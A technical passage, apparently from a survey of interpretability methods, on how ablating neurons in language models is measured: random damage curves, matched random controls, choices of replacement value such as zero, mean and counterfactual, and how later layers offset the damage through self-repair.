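How robust the model looks depends on the measure. At a ratio of 0.006, perplexity has risen by only 26% and the MMLU score has fallen by 19%, but the Math500 score has fallen by 56%. This is probably because a math solution requires generating a long chain of steps, any of which can go wrong, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one letter. All the scores reach 0 near a ratio of 0.10.

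MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had lost every fact but still picked an option would score about 0.25. Llama scores below that from a ratio of 0.03 onward, and at 0.10 it scores 0. It must be failing to produce usable answers, which indicates broken output rather than lost facts. The same holds for the zeros after keystone ablation. In Qwen3-8B, perplexity on C4 rose only from 15.74 to 19.53 when those zeros appeared. The model still predicted the next token of existing text fairly well but could no longer complete any benchmark task. This may be partly because a model answering a question has to build on its own earlier errors, while a perplexity test always supplies the correct preceding text.

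Could such a curve show how many neurons a fact depends on? Suppose each fact needs k particular neurons and fails if any of them goes. The share of facts that survive is then

(1 − p)ᵏ

If a fact needs all k of its neurons, zeroing a random 1% of neurons loses 1% of facts when k = 1 and 63% when k = 100. If facts were instead stored redundantly, so that any one of r neurons was enough to supply a fact, a share 1 − pʳ of facts would survive zeroing a share p of neurons, and the curve would stay nearly flat until p was large.

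At a ratio of 0.006, for example, Llama keeps about 71% of its MMLU margin above the guessing level of 0.25, which corresponds to k ≈ 57. This seems to rule out the simplest picture, in which each answer depends on one unit and zeroing that unit affects nothing else. It doesn't show that each fact occupies 57 units, because MMLU also tests reasoning and reading, the sweep also removed parts of attention, and general damage would produce the same curve.

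The curve is also noisy. Between ratios of 0.008 and 0.01, the MGSM score rises from 0.340 to 0.398 and the Math500 score from 0.106 to 0.130, even though about 2,900 more neurons are zeroed. Differences of a few hundredths between neighboring rows therefore mean little. Shuffling the neurons once, zeroing them in that order, and repeating the procedure with new shuffles can reduce this noise. Within one shuffle, each larger set contains the smaller ones, so a change in the score reflects only the added neurons.

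### How often a random draw hits the units that matter

The sweep has no error bars, and a short calculation shows why that matters. If each unit has a 1% chance of being zeroed, the probability that all 90 keystone units escape is

0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40

At a ratio of 0.001, the probability that a random sample contains no keystone units is 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 0.91. So roughly 60% of random 1% samples would include at least one keystone unit, but only 9% of 0.1% samples would.

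Ji and colleagues do not show that zeroing one keystone unit is enough to cause a collapse. If it were, repeated 1% samples would fall into two groups, with about 40% scoring well and 60% scoring near 0. Their average MMLU score would be around 0.29, which is not close to the score of any sample. If damage accumulated gradually, the samples might all score near the reported 0.497. One sample isn't enough to tell these cases apart, and an average with an error bar could also mislead, so it is better to plot every sample. At a ratio of 0.001, three seeds would all miss the keystone set about three times in four, and someone who ran only those three could easily conclude that no sample of this size causes a collapse.

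Two other studies suggest that a collapse can require zeroing several units together. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked units by how much their activations changed when noise was added to the input, then zeroed them one after another. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled by DeepSeek, zeroing three units was enough to cause a collapse. Asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.738 after the first unit was zeroed and 0.457 after the second. After the third, the probability fell to 0.000005, and "Paris" ranked 30,698th among all tokens. The three units were in the last matrix of feed-forward layers, so this study also uses "neuron" in a broader sense.

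Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images. They zeroed units at the gate of its feed-forward layers, which zeroes the hidden neuron's whole activation because SiLU(0) is 0. As they zeroed the first four neurons, the descriptions matched the images less and less well, but perplexity hardly changed. When they zeroed the fifth, perplexity on pictures of cars rose to about 8,560, compared with 2.26 in the intact model, and the model produced no text. In repeated trials, zeroing random sets of the same size had a negligible effect. A second image model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons were zeroed, depending on the type of object in the picture, so not every model depends on so few neurons.

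Random ablation measures how well a model withstands typical damage, but it can't rule out a small set of neurons whose removal makes the model collapse. If a collapse requires zeroing three particular neurons, a random 1% sample contains all three about once in a million draws, and a 10% sample about once in a thousand. The average curve may also be smooth even when every run collapsed suddenly, if the runs collapsed at different points.

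### Random masks on weights

Roll and colleagues randomly zeroed individual weights instead of neurons. They took five models with about one billion parameters each, from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, and damaged one matrix in one layer at a time. They tested seven kinds of matrix, four in attention and three in the feed-forward layer (gate, up and down). They set each weight in the chosen matrix to zero with probability s, the severity, using values of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

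The formula for random masks still applies to the down matrix, which holds the write vectors, with s in place of p. The expected squared error is the same because |vᵢ|² is the sum of the squares of the coordinates of vᵢ. But each large neuron now loses part of its write vector instead of all or none of it, so the error varies less from one random mask to another. The formula doesn't hold for the gate matrix, because the mask changes the input to a nonlinear function.

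The damaged models answered 20 prompts from a test based on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms. It found at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. Outputs were more often vague, off-topic, repetitive or made up of stock phrases after feed-forward damage, and some gate lesions reduced the output to "the, the, the". Roll and colleagues report that attention damage affected word forms and fluency relatively more, although false starts, one of the fluency symptoms, were more common after feed-forward damage.

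These rates need to be compared with those of intact models, because small models that always choose the most probable token often repeat themselves even without damage. On open-ended prompts, the average rate of repetition, stock phrases and off-topic answers was 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in intact ones. The difference between feed-forward and attention damage was also small, at 3.7 percentage points across the whole symptom profile, though it grew to 8.1 points when the whole matrix was zeroed. The average difference is reliable, but a single damaged model's symptoms are a poor guide to which component was damaged.

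Larger models tolerated more damage. Roll and colleagues used the same test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found no detectable symptoms when they damaged a single layer. When they masked several layers at once, zeroing 25% of the gate weights raised the rate of repetition loops to 41%, while zeroing the same share of the attention keys left it at 2%. So a damage curve from one layer can't replace a curve from the whole model, and a fraction such as 25% means little without the number of layers it applies to.

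### Building a fair control

If the targeted neurons are mostly in early layers and the random ones are spread evenly, a difference in damage may only reflect depth. Roll and colleagues found that lesions in early layers mattered most and lesions beyond about 70% of a model's depth had almost no effect. Stratifying by layer avoids this problem by drawing as many random neurons from each layer as the targeted set has there. It also helps with damage curves, since it prevents one draw from taking unusually many neurons from a sensitive layer. Ji and colleagues probably stratified their sweep, since every neuron count they used is a multiple of 32, the number of layers in the model.

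Matching the count in each layer doesn't match the amount of signal removed. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a vision-language model judges hazards, adds a control for this. For each targeted neuron, it takes a different neuron from the same layer whose average absolute activation is within 10% of the target's, or the nearest available one. The formula for random masks suggests including the length of the write vector as well, which gives this procedure:

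```
repeat R times:
    for each layer L:
        for each targeted neuron i in L:
            draw an unused, untargeted neuron j from L with
                average |m[j]| * length(v[j]) within 10% of i's
    zero all the drawn neurons and record the score

compare the targeted score with all R random scores
```

Even this matches neurons only one by one. Two sets with terms of the same size can still remove very different totals if the terms reinforce one another in one set and cancel in the other. For sparse-autoencoder features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features until the combined vector they write to the residual stream is about as long as that of the targeted features. The two sets may then differ in number. Studies that zero individual weights can match on weight size instead. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the random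 set has the same number of weights as the targeted one in every matrix and in each of ten size ranges.

Roll and colleagues paired feed-forward lesions with attention lesions in the same layer that had shifted the next-token probabilities by nearly the same amount. Across 96 pairs in two models, the symptom profiles still differed by a median of 28 percentage points. This makes it less likely that feed-forward lesions produce different symptoms merely because they are larger.

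The result of a control can also depend on the measure. Zeroing the gate matrices in the first 13 layers of Gemma 3 1B shortened its answers by 96%, while zeroing the same number of weights at random made them about a third longer. The random damage looked mild by answer length, but 97% of outputs after it had at least one symptom, compared with 90% after zeroing the gate matrices.

### Choosing the fraction and the number of repeats

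A control is informative only while random damage remains small. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, located the units that responded most strongly to 67 grammatical patterns in seven models, zeroed them, and tested whether the models still preferred grammatical sentences. Their units are coordinates of the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons, but the lesson about fractions carries over:

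| Share of units zeroed | Accuracy lost, targeted units | Accuracy lost, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1% | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5% | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |

Zeroing the targeted 0.5% of units does more than five times as much damage as zeroing a random 0.5%. At 5% the difference almost disappears, because removing any 5% of the units badly harms the models. Someone who tested only at 5% might have concluded that the targeted units matter no more than random ones.

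*Prune to Probe* (2026) zeroes feed-forward activations only during short tests of whether a model can stop reasoning and answer. It rejects any case where random ablation alone changes the result too much, however large the gap between targeted and random ablation. The random baseline can also change with the task. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compares targeted units with random sets from five seeds. Without a priming sentence before the test item, ablating random sets of attention and feed-forward units reduced accuracy by less than 1%, while ablating the targeted units reduced it by about 3%. With a priming sentence, random damage to the models' hidden states had a larger effect, so a baseline from one condition would not have worked for the other.

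The number of random sets needed depends on the claim. If the targeted set were no different from the random sets, the probability that it would do more damage than all R of them would be 1/(R + 1). That is 20% with four random sets and just under 5% with the 20 sets per control in *FearCaut-Qwen*. Rare catastrophic outcomes take many more random sets to find. If an outcome occurs in 1% of random sets, it takes about 300 sets to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

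Variation between random masks can be almost as large as the effect under study. Roll and colleagues used one random mask per condition in their main experiment, then checked some conditions with more. In Gemma 3 1B at 75% severity, they compared features such as length and repetition across five masks. Outputs from two masks on the same kind of matrix differed almost as much as outputs from attention and feed-forward damage (2.42 against 2.51 on their scale). Symptoms showed a somewhat clearer difference between components, 0.173 compared with 0.135 between masks. Zeroing an entire matrix avoids the problem because it involves no random mask.

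New masks don't show how much a result depends on the prompts. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, a study of how neurons respond to Python code, Wilam (2026) measures this separately by generating two sets of prompts from the same written specification and using the disagreement between their results as the unit of noise. An ablation study could do the same by testing the same random masks on several sets of factual prompts. It needs more masks if the scores vary mostly between masks, and more facts if they vary mostly between prompt sets.

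## Zero as a replacement value

More masks and more prompts reduce random error, but they can't correct a bias that every mask shares. Most of the ablations described so far replaced activations with zero. If a neuron rarely takes that value in ordinary runs, later layers receive an input unlike any in training. The output may then get worse for reasons that have little to do with what the neuron contributed.

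Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, therefore expect an ablation to do damage in two ways. In symbols, if a is the replacement value,

increase in loss = D + N(a)

D is the damage from losing the information the neuron provided about the text. It is the same for every constant a, because no constant carries information about the text. N(a) is the damage from the disturbance. Pochinkov and colleagues expect N(a) to grow as a moves away from the neuron's default activation, which is its value when the text contains none of the features the neuron detects.

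They tested this working model on attention neurons, which are the coordinates of the vector that an attention head assembles from other positions. They left out feed-forward neurons because the activation function skews their values positive, which complicates the analysis. Most attention neurons had activations spread evenly around zero. A minority had activations centered elsewhere, and at least one had two peaks, neither at zero.

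Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, similarly distinguish "deletion", the loss of information, from "spoofing", which can happen in two ways. The new value may make the model treat the prompt as a different prompt. Giving a neuron the activation it has on a prompt about Germany, while the rest of the model processes "The capital of Poland is", risks this. The new value may also conflict with the information from the intact components and produce a state that no training text produced, which is a risk when zeroing a neuron that is never near zero.

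### A neuron with a large constant part

Suppose a neuron's activation m is 3, 4 or 5 equally often across a set of prompts. Its mean is 4, so m = 4 + d, where d is −1, 0 or 1. Only d varies between prompts. The neuron also adds 4v to the residual stream on every prompt, where v is its output vector. This constant term acts like a bias, and the later layers learned their weights with it in place.

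Replacing m with a changes the stream by (a − m)v. If v has length 1, the average squared size of this change is:

- 4² + 2/3 = 16.67 when a is zero
- 2/3 = 0.67 when a is the mean
- 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 when a comes from an independently drawn prompt

Zeroing and mean replacement both remove all of d. Zeroing also removes the constant, which accounts for 96% of its squared change and makes that change 25 times as large as the one from mean replacement.

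This can be misleading. Suppose, ignoring normalization, that a later neuron has the activation ReLU(3 − m), which is 0 on all of these prompts. Zeroing the earlier neuron raises the later one's activation to 3, so the later neuron writes a vector that it never writes on these prompts in an ordinary run. If that vector lowers the logit of "Warsaw", we would conclude that a fact was lost, even if d had nothing to do with Poland. Mean replacement keeps the later neuron's activation at 0.

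If the neuron is instead between 3 and 5 only on questions about countries, and near zero on all other text, the constant 4 gives later layers information about the topic. Zeroing the neuron removes that information, even though zero is an ordinary value for it. Replacing the activation with its average over country questions would keep the information, so the test would not show its effect. The average over general text would be close to zero. Whether a constant is only a bias therefore depends on the prompts over which it is constant.

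The same separation applies to random masks. The previous section gave the expected squared error of a layer's output y after zeroing a random share p of its neurons. With mean replacement, only each neuron's deviation from its mean, dᵢ, disappears, so the formula becomes

expected |ŷ − y|² = p²|y − ȳ|² + p(1 − p) × sum of dᵢ²|vᵢ|²

where ȳ is the layer's average output. At p = 1, a mean-ablated layer still writes ȳ, whereas a zero-ablated layer writes nothing except any output bias. A damage curve from zero ablation thus includes the loss of the average output, which says nothing about any particular prompt.

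### What the alternatives test

Let m(x) be the neuron's activation on prompt x. The common replacement values answer different questions:

| Replacement | Value in place of m(x) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the neuron writes nothing? |
| Mean | Average of m(x′) over reference prompts x′ | How much do departures from the neuron's average matter? |
| Resampled | m(x′) for a random other prompt x′ | What happens if the neuron responds to the wrong prompt? |
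| Counterfactual | m(x*) for a matched prompt x* with a different answer | Does the neuron carry the difference between these prompts? |
| Optimal | The constant a* with the lowest expected loss | How well can the model do without the neuron's prompt-specific signal? |

Mean replacement keeps the constant part, but the mean can be an unusual value for the neuron. A neuron that is 0 on 90% of prompts and 10 on the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. To avoid this, Pochinkov and colleagues propose "peak ablation", which uses the neuron's most common activation, 0 in this example.

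Resampling always gives the neuron a value that it takes on some real prompt. The combination of activations can still be unrealistic, because the neuron's value comes from one prompt while the rest of the model is processing another.

Counterfactual replacement is the narrowest test of a particular fact. "The capital of Poland is" and "The capital of Germany is" share a language and a relation, so the neurons that handle these have similar activations on both prompts, and the swap hardly changes them. Zeroing removes those activations too. But the swap may also promote "Berlin", which can shrink the logit difference between the two capitals even if "Warsaw" loses no support. The prompts must also line up token by token, which is hard to arrange for many kinds of text. Li and Janson describe a more neutral version that swaps in random names instead of a chosen wrong answer.

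They proposed the last method in the table, optimal ablation, to get as close as possible to deletion alone. It replaces the activation with

a* = the a that minimizes the average over x of L(output with m set to a, ordinary output)

where L measures how far the two outputs differ. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. The proof is short: a method that draws its values at random, independently of the prompt, has an expected loss equal to the average of the losses of those values, and an average can't be lower than the lowest loss any constant achieves. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so they can't beat a* either. All these methods delete the neuron's whole signal about the prompt, so whatever damage they do beyond that of a* comes from spoofing. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and search by gradient descent.

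The comparison covered whole attention heads and feed-forward layers of the smallest GPT-2 model. The model had to finish sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. This task tests retrieval from the context rather than recall of stored facts.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual damage |
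|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant, so nearly 90% of the measured loss was disturbance. Zeroing also ranked the components differently from the other methods, which is a bigger problem than the inflated loss for anyone trying to find the important ones. These figures describe whole components of a 2019 model, and the share for a single neuron may be very different.

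A similar choice affected a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Li and Janson hid the subject of each prompt by changing its embedding, then restored the ordinary outputs of five consecutive attention layers to see how much of the right answer's probability returned. When they hid the subject with random noise, restoring layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. When they used trained constants, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while the average for windows centered on layers 15 to 23 was 1.7%, down from 7.0% with noise. Recall therefore looked concentrated in a few layers with constants, rather than spread over many as it did with noise.

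Optimal constants also have a weakness, because they depend on the test prompts. If most of the answers in a test set were "Paris", the best constant might promote "Paris" and so help the model answer, even though it would carry no information about the individual prompt.

### How much the choice changes results

For attention neurons centered near zero, the choice of constant made only a modest difference. Pochinkov and colleagues ablated a random 50% of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, whose ordinary loss on varied text was 1.89. The loss rose to 2.35 with peak values, 2.43 with means and 2.49 with zeros. D is the same for all three constants, so the gap between zero and peak must come from N(a). This gap is 0.14 of the 0.60 increase under zeroing, or 23%, although the error on each figure is 0.06 to 0.08. Replacing activations with values from random characters, random tokens or generated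 text raised the loss much more, to between 4.52 and 5.88.

The ranking of replacement values wasn't stable. With 90% of the attention neurons ablated in RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-blank model like BERT, accuracy was 11.2% with zeros, 10.5% with means and 6.4% with peak values. When so few neurons are intact, setting each ablated neuron to its own typical value may no longer be a good choice for the whole set.

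Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their grammar experiment with mean ablation. In five of their seven models, the drops in accuracy under zero ablation and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL.

The high correlations are only weak support for zeroing, because the "mean" in this experiment was one number, averaged over all units in all layers. In the five models where the two methods agreed best, its absolute value was between about 0.00001 and 0.0001. Setting a unit to that number is nearly the same as zeroing it, so the two methods were almost bound to agree. A unit's own average could still be far from zero, since positive and negative averages cancel. GPT-2's means often differed significantly from zero, which fits its low correlation, but the study gives no such explanation for Gemma. The study's units also aren't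 feed-forward neurons, so the result is only indirect evidence about those.

The random controls changed more than the targeted results:

| Units replaced (1%) | Accuracy lost with zero | Accuracy lost with mean |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 7.61 points | 7.88 points |
| Random | 1.68 points | 5.82 points |

Zeroing targeted units did 4.5 times as much damage as zeroing random ones, but with mean replacement the ratio was only 1.4. The replacement value barely changed in five of the models, so GPT-2 and Gemma probably account for most of the increase in damage from replacing random units. One average for all units may be a worse replacement than zero for many of them.

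A similar problem arises with weights. When *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* replaced weights with the mean of the whole matrix, the effect on next-token probabilities was almost the same as with zeros, because that mean is tiny compared with individual weights. Means of single rows or columns gave less consistent results. How closely mean and zero replacement agree therefore depends partly on how many values are averaged.

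Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, provide more direct evidence, because their units are feed-forward neurons defined by the full gated product. They asked whether language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning rely on different neurons. For each of 46 tasks, they picked the top 0.1% of neurons, replaced those neurons' activations and tested the model on the other tasks. They compared three replacement values in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where 0.1% is about 1,770 neurons. Each cell gives the average accuracy lost, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains:

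| Domain of the neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods support the claim that the neurons matter more within their own domain, but the size of the effect varies by method. Physical-reasoning neurons seem twice as important under zeroing as under mean replacement, while formal and social reasoning neurons seem more important under mean replacement. Since zeroing sometimes does less damage than mean replacement, it can't simply be mean replacement plus some extra disturbance.

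Counterfactual values did two to eight times as much damage within a domain as the other two. Han and colleagues explain that such a value is "actively misleading" because it pushes the model toward the answer to the other prompt. The way they chose neurons probably also contributed. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two matched prompts by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that activation. A neuron with a large activation that is identical on both prompts therefore scores zero, even if zeroing it would do a lot of damage.

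A method that finds important neurons under one replacement value may miss them under another. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested several ways of ranking a model's internal parts. Gradient-based methods that did well when the replacement values came from another input did much worse under zero ablation.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared zero and mean replacement values in five gated models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with at most 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they selected the feed-forward neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They then either zeroed these neurons or replaced each one's activation with its average at the same token position over altered versions of the test prompts.

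The accuracy drops under the two replacements correlated at 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the neurons were ranked. For neurons that recurred on at least 75% or 85% of the prompts, the correlations were between 0.91 and 0.98. The main conclusion, that removing a task's own neurons lowers its accuracy more than removing another task's, held under both replacements.

With one ranking method, however, that difference averaged 29.4 percentage points under zeroing and 36.1 under mean replacement, and in Llama 3.2 3B it rose from 19.9 to 32.2. The choice of reference prompts may explain the increase. Mean activations over prompts from the task under test preserve whatever those prompts share, such as the answer format. Setting another task's neurons to these means should therefore do less incidental harm than zeroing them.

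Results for attention heads also vary. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for math word problems lowered the score by 40.6 points, and mean replacement lowered it by 36.3. The difference is well within the reported variation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) calls zeroing heads "harsher" than mean replacement and uses it only as a secondary check. When that study kept a chosen set of heads and zeroed the rest, the share of accuracy retained varied more than it did with mean replacement. The study also warns that good accuracy in such a test may come partly from removing heads that had been interfering.

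### When zero is a defensible choice

Zero is a practical replacement value because it needs no reference prompts, matched pairs or training. Two research groups that zero the same neurons perform exactly the same intervention, whereas "mean ablation" can refer to an average over general text, the test prompts, altered prompts or all units at once. Zeroing also shows literally what the model does without a neuron's term.

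Zero is also an ordinary value for many feed-forward neurons. In the ReLU model that Geva and colleagues studied, at least half of a layer's neurons were typically inactive, so zero was the most common activation. Gated neurons can have positive or negative activations, so their averages may be near zero. The evidence that this is usually true is mostly indirect, but the high correlations in Li and Subramani's gated models are consistent with it.

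Mean replacement can also be less stable than zeroing. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ablated neurons in reward models, which learn to score chatbot responses by human preference. They chose neurons with high average activations, so zeroing should remove large constants. Even so, results varied much more between training runs under mean replacement. For one version of SmolLM2 135M, accuracy averaged 34.2% with a reported variance of 42.7 under mean replacement, compared with 61.4% and 1.8 under zeroing. They used zeroing for the rest of their experiments.

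Some of that instability may come from how Tanwar and Atanasova define an activation. SmolLM2 has gated layers, and they treat the gate's output as the activation. Zeroing the gate's output makes the neuron's output zero, but fixing it at its mean leaves the "up" term free to vary, so the neuron still writes a signal that depends on the text. GPT-2's results were also unstable, though, and it has no gate. In one SmolLM2 360M model, accuracy fell to 6.7% under mean replacement, compared with 50.9% under zeroing. Guessing between two responses would give 50%, and losing information should not push a model below that, so either the new values systematically favored the wrong response or many pairs tied and counted as errors.

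Stable results don't prove that zeroing measures only lost information, since it could add much the same disturbance every time. The defense of zero depends on the particular neurons and prompts. If a neuron's activation has mean μ and variance σ² on the test prompts, the constant's share of the squared change from zeroing is

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

The share of a neuron's mean squared activation that comes from its mean is 96% for the neuron with values from 3 to 5, and about 1% for a neuron with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1. Researchers can calculate this share from ordinary runs before they ablate anything. If it is high, they have reason to repeat the experiment with each neuron's own mean in place of zero, and to check the neuron on general text in case its constant value is itself a signal.

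The defense is weakest for neurons that researchers select for high activity. These neurons often have large average activations, so zeroing them removes much larger constants than zeroing random neurons does. The selected neurons could then look special even if their prompt-specific signal were ordinary. This worry does not apply to Ji and colleagues' keystone units, because holding them at their averages also brought every score to 0. Still, neither zero nor mean replacement controls the size of the change an ablation makes, a problem covered in *How the rest of the network offsets the damage*.

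Zero can be the wrong replacement value for a particular prompt even when it is the neuron's most common value. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on "The capital of Poland is" but normally inactive on text about other topics. If we zero it on this prompt, hundreds of other neurons still respond to Poland, so later layers receive a combination of activations that may never have occurred in training. Checking each neuron's distribution separately can't reveal this, because each activation may be common on its own.

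## How the rest of the network offsets the damage

An ablation can leave an answer almost unchanged even if the ablated component supplied much of it. Later layers compute from the altered residual stream, and their outputs often change in ways that make up for part of what was removed. Researchers call this self-repair. Because of it, a small effect doesn't by itself show that the component contributed little.

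Rushing and Nanda measure the difference as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by more than 0.5, the result is negative, meaning later components contributed less to it without the head.

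### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied this in 2023 with a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated its direct effect on the logit of the model's top token. They then replaced the layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts, and measured the total effect. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect on most prompts and in most layers. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

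Two kinds of change explained the gap. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The other change was in some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top token. They lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was ablated.

Backup and cancellation are easy to confuse because removing a component can leave the output unchanged in both cases. Suppose the output is y = x + f, where x comes from the component under test and f comes from a later one. If f is zero while x is intact and takes on x's original value when x is removed, y stays the same because f replaces x. If f is always −x, y is zero both before and after the ablation because f was already canceling x.

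In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for more of the recovery after ablations in early layers, and feed-forward layers accounted for almost all of it after ablations at layer 23. Wang and colleagues, who had earlier found "backup heads" in the smallest GPT-2, suspected that training with dropout had made the model robust to missing parts. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

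### Normalization and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda followed up in 2024 by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the prediction improved after the ablation.

Part of the repair came from the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by its size and so enlarges the remaining logits when an ablation shortens the stream. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the tokens on which it had the largest direct effects. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used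 its mean output, and on all of them when they used zero.

Another part came from individual feed-forward neurons that oppose the removed signal. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, the net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the measured self-repair is 0.7x. In Llama 7B, the last-layer neuron with the largest repair effect, out of 11,008, offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

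The neurons that offset the damage change with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested, so researchers can't prevent this kind of repair by zeroing a fixed list of neurons. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that it does have one. They tested four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The models answered "True" or "False" to statements that came in pairs, one true and one false, differing only in the fact asserted, such as "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and "The capital of Poland is Berlin". For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs depending on the model. They then measured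 the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

The core consists of one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the verdict gap by 52.7% in Llama, 53.9% in Gemma, 54.9% in Qwen and 56.6% in Mistral. This swap removes the core's support for the right verdict and adds support for the wrong one. If the response is roughly linear, removing the support alone would reduce the gap by only about half as much.

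To compare different replacement values, they put them on one scale. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the current statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Then m = (a + a′)/2 is the midpoint, Δ = a′ − a is the contrast, and setting the activation to v gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

The ordinary run has a dose of +1, a full swap has −1, and the midpoint, which favors neither verdict, has 0. In an invented example, a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one:

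| Activation set to | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Zeroing this neuron removes its signal about truth only when the midpoint between its activations on the true and false statements is zero. Here, zeroing reverses the signal on the true statement, pushing the activation past its value on the false one. On the false statement, it strengthens the signal, so the model should become more confident in the right answer.

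Mean ablation is neutral on average if half the reference statements are true and half are false, but it is not neutral for each pair. When a pair's contrast is small, even a small distance from the midpoint is a large dose, and Ahmad and colleagues measured doses of up to 5.1 in either direction. Replacing the activation with one from a random statement usually gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether that statement is true or false. Two ablations of the same neuron can therefore differ in strength and direction. This makes the later layers' responses look noisier than they are.

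### Opposition before any ablation

Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured how components after the core respond to the dose. They examined neurons, along with comparable directions in attention heads, whose write vectors promote or suppress words related to truth. To find a component's contribution E, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the verdict gap fell. A positive E means that the component supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, they propose

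E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. Components with a positive γ pass the core's signal on and are called relays, while those with a negative γ oppose it and are called counterweights. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

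One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma. On true statements its fitted values are own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73, so the line gives E = −1.06 in the ordinary run and +0.40 after a full swap. The measured values were −1.42 and +0.47. The neuron responds to the core in the same way in both runs, by working against it. After the swap the core promotes the wrong verdict, so working against it helps the right verdict instead of hurting it.

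On this account, the counterweight was already opposing the core before the ablation, and weakening the core reveals this opposition without activating anything new. An ordinary ablation study can't test this because it measures only two points, one with the core intact and one with it removed. These fit a straight line, but they also fit a component that stays inactive until the core's signal drops below some threshold.

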